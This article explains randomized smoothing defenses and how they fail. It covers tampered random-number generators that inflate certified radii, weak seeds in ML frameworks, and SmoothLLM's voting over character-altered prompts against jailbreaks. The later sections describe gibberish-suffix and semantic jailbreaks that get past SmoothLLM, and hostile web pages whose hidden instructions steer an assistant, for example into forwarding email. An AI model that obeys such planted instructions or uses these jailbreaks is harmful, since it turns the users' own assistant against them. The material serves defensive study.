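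Algorithms that summarize a long stream of data from a random sample have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* (2021) describes an adversary who gradually learns the algorithm's random bits and uses them to manipulate later data. Small samples can then become very unrepresentative, though a moderately larger sample solves the problem for some common sampling methods.

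A vote that loses its guarantee may still keep most of its robustness. Fixing the seed made little difference to the votes that Lucas and colleagues tested, but they used a standard gradient attack. A stronger attack might find adversarial inputs that the guarantee would have ruled out.

### Tampering with the generator

Smoothing can also fail when the noise is unpredictable but has the wrong distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who alters the software that supplies the random numbers. This attacker doesn't need the weights or the victim's seed, but must get altered code onto the victim's system, for instance through a software library. Such an attack has a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a backdoored generator that became the default in a widely used security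 product.

Their first attack replaces the Gaussian noise. They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies of each. With unaltered noise, the smoothed classifier got 374 pictures right. Uniform noise reduced this to 140, which a developer would notice. Noise that followed the bell curve but was always positive reduced it only to 314. Among the pictures whose label stayed the same, 28% received a radius at least 1.5 times too large. Dahiya and colleagues think this smaller loss of accuracy could escape notice because smoothing always reduces accuracy somewhat, but a developer who had tested the model with unaltered noise would probably see it.

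The second attack is better hidden. NumPy, a common numerical library, makes each Gaussian number from 64 random bits. Eight bits select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the number's position within the slice. Dahiya and colleagues describe their attack as changing one bit in 64. This is literally true of the version that turns negative numbers positive, but other versions alter the slice or the position.

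| What the attacker alters | Pictures with a radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, strongest setting | 28% | 81 times |
| Sign, subtlest setting | 9% | 18 times |
| Slice, strongest setting | 26% | 41 times |
| Slice, subtlest setting | 7% | 6 times |
| Position, strongest setting | 4% | 2 times |

Changing the sign probably works because it makes the copies more alike. If every number is positive, the noise raises each pixel value by about 51 steps on average, and its standard deviation falls from 64 steps to 38. The votes then agree more often, and the formula, which still assumes σ = 0.25, converts the extra agreement into a larger radius.

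The 81-fold increase is an extreme case. With 10,000 copies, the procedure can't report a radius above about 0.8, so that picture's radius without tampering was at most 0.01. For 24% of pictures, the same tampering didn't increase the radius.

An inflated radius leads people to trust answers that an attacker can change. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified images with changes of up to 1.5 times the untampered radius and succeeded 17% of the time. At up to twice the radius, they succeeded 53% of the time. An attacker could also shrink the radius, making the victim waste computing time or discard good answers.

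Standard tests detected the tampering only when they examined enough output. NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random bits. On sequences of a million bits, three of them, including a simple count of zeros and ones, detected every version of the attack. The subtlest sign attack passed that count in 299 of 1,000 runs, while a good generator should pass at least 980. But NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits, and the subtlest attacks became detectable only above about 100,000. A separate test of whether 5,000 finished numbers followed the bell curve detected every sign attack but missed the subtlest slice attack.

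Longer tests would therefore help, but they can't reveal whether someone knows the seed. A generator that always starts from the same public seed can pass all of them, even though anyone can compute its output.

### Seeds and generators in machine-learning software

The 2026 study by Prabhu and colleagues, which found seeds taken from clocks and fixed text, also found less obvious weaknesses. The TensorFlow version of Keras picks its default seed from only a billion possibilities (about 30 bits), so an attacker can try them all. NumPy gets an unpredictable seed from the operating system, but none of its generators is cryptographically secure. On CPUs, PyTorch usually uses the Mersenne Twister, whose internal state an attacker can recover from enough of its output. The attacker can then compute every later number, however unpredictable the seed was.

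Dahiya and colleagues call NumPy's default generator, PCG64, cryptographically secure and certified by NIST. Prabhu and colleagues are right to disagree, because passing statistical tests doesn't show that a generator is unpredictable.

Privacy software needs secure noise but often lacks it by default. Opacus, which adds privacy protection to PyTorch, offers a cryptographic generator but leaves it off by default because it is slower. The add-on that supplies the generator hasn't been updated since 2021 and takes extra effort to use with current versions. TensorFlow Privacy seeds some of its noise from the clock. Most frameworks mainly test that their generators give the same numbers for the same seed, and few test the distribution of those numbers.

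Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to fix some of these problems without changing the frameworks' source code. It replaces PyTorch's random functions while the program runs and has two modes. The static mode supplies a generator seeded by the operating system whenever the program hasn't provided one, and uses a cryptographic generator for privacy noise. The dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on the numbers.

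RNGGuard's static mode increased the time for one round of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds and made private training take 16.5% longer. In dynamic mode, the same ordinary round took 132 seconds. Running the tests in parallel and checking only every tenth sequence reduced the overhead, but private training still took 108 seconds, compared with 55 without RNGGuard.

RNGGuard would only partly protect a smoothing defense. The static mode would correct a missing or carelessly chosen default seed, but it seems to use the cryptographic generator only for privacy noise. The dynamic mode tests samples of 100 numbers, so it would probably miss the subtlest tampering by Dahiya and colleagues, which passed a test on 5,000. At its threshold, it would also falsely flag an untampered generator in about one in 100 tests.

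### What a victim's device needs

The stated error rate holds against a remote attacker only if the attacker can't know the noise when preparing the picture. The device therefore needs an unpredictable seed and a cryptographic generator, and it should draw new noise after each picture arrives. Fresh draws help an attacker who resubmits a picture, so the device may also have to limit attempts.

The noise must be unpredictable and have the right distribution, so before release a developer should test a long sample of the finished Gaussian numbers as well as the random bits used to generate them.

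A vote over 100 copies of a 224 × 224 color picture uses about 15 million random numbers. Dahiya and colleagues warn that secure generators can be too slow for machine learning, but the device also has to run the network 100 times, which probably takes longer than generating the noise.

### Voting over altered prompts

Language models have a similar defense. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparent gibberish that an attacker has optimized against the model. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that these strings often stop working if a few characters change.

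SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and sends each copy to the model. A separate check decides whether each reply is harmful. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful replies. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

Without SmoothLLM, the best-known gibberish attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available models. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both. Against jailbreaks in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

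The model has to answer once per copy, and the altered characters make it less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss by using the copies only to detect attacks. If the vote found none, the model answered the original prompt.

Voting helps only if an attack fails on most copies. If a prompt gets a harmful reply from 30% of altered copies, at least six out of ten copies will give harmful replies only 4.7% of the time. If the prompt works on 70% of copies, this rises to 85%, so voting makes the attack more likely to succeed than it would be against a single altered copy.

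Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition. The vote blocks an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if each of the N copies gets a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

To block 95% of attempts, each of ten copies needs a refusal rate of 89%, and each of 100 copies needs 62%. The formula doesn't show whether a particular attack meets the condition.

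### Why the guarantee for prompts is weaker

The theorem for pictures holds for any classifier and any small change, but SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attacker's added string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. An attacker who knows about the defense has good reason to look for a string that can still work after that many changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. As they changed more characters, attacks succeeded less often but didn't fail completely. For one type of change on Llama 2, the fitted success rate levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that a sufficiently altered copy succeeds with probability at most ε. In their example, with ε = 5% and k = 6, ten copies are typically enough to block at least 95% of attacks. They also state that the attacker must not have the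 random seeds.

Their estimate of ε is an average over many attacks, so it can hide a few that always work, as with pictures sent to many phones. If one string in 20 worked on every copy and the rest worked on none, the average would still be 5%, but the vote would never stop that string.

Robey and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to SmoothLLM. Gradients can't pass through random changes to characters, so the attacker optimized against a similar defense that allows gradients. The resulting prompts were no more successful than ordinary attack prompts. This is limited evidence, since the attack may have failed only because the substitute was a poor match for SmoothLLM.

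Later attacks did better against SmoothLLM. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that the defense weakened two older attacks but not the paper's own, which depends more on a prompt's meaning than on its exact wording. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) also found SmoothLLM largely ineffective, and one model was easier to attack with the defense on. Neither attack seems to rely on predicting the random changes, so keeping the seed secret wouldn't have helped.

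Garbled text may make a model less safe, because safety training contains little of it. Part of the increase might also be measurement error, since Robey and colleagues found that some automatic judges count a reply as harmful when it contains only a complaint that the prompt makes no sense.

In *EvoDefense* (2026), between 0% and 94.2% of attacks succeeded despite SmoothLLM, depending on the model and the attack. These were transfer attacks, so even prompts prepared elsewhere can get through.

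Lin and colleagues try to avoid garbled text by repairing each altered copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. They report that this works better than earlier defenses, including against attackers who adapt to it. But *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) warns that paraphrasing with a second language model takes more computing time, and that the second model may need protection too.

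### A local user and a hostile document

Someone who runs a language model on their own computer can skip SmoothLLM, because it is a separate program around the model. They can send a prompt straight to the model without knowing the seed or finding a prompt that survives SmoothLLM's random changes. They still have to get past the model's own training.

The vote is more likely to help when someone else's assistant reads a hostile document, such as a web page with hidden instructions. The document's author has to finish the text before the assistant draws its random changes, so they are a committed attacker even if they have the model's weights. If they could predict the seed, they could write text that works after those particular changes.

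None of these studies tested hostile documents, and SmoothLLM would need some adjustment to handle them. Its vote is based on whether replies are harmful, but a hidden instruction might be to forward an email, which looks harmless in itself. The program would have to compare the actions each copy leads to, and wait for the vote before carrying any of them out. Even then, SmoothLLM would probably work best against gibberish strings, because an instruction in plain English is usually still understandable with a few wrong letters and would survive in most copies.
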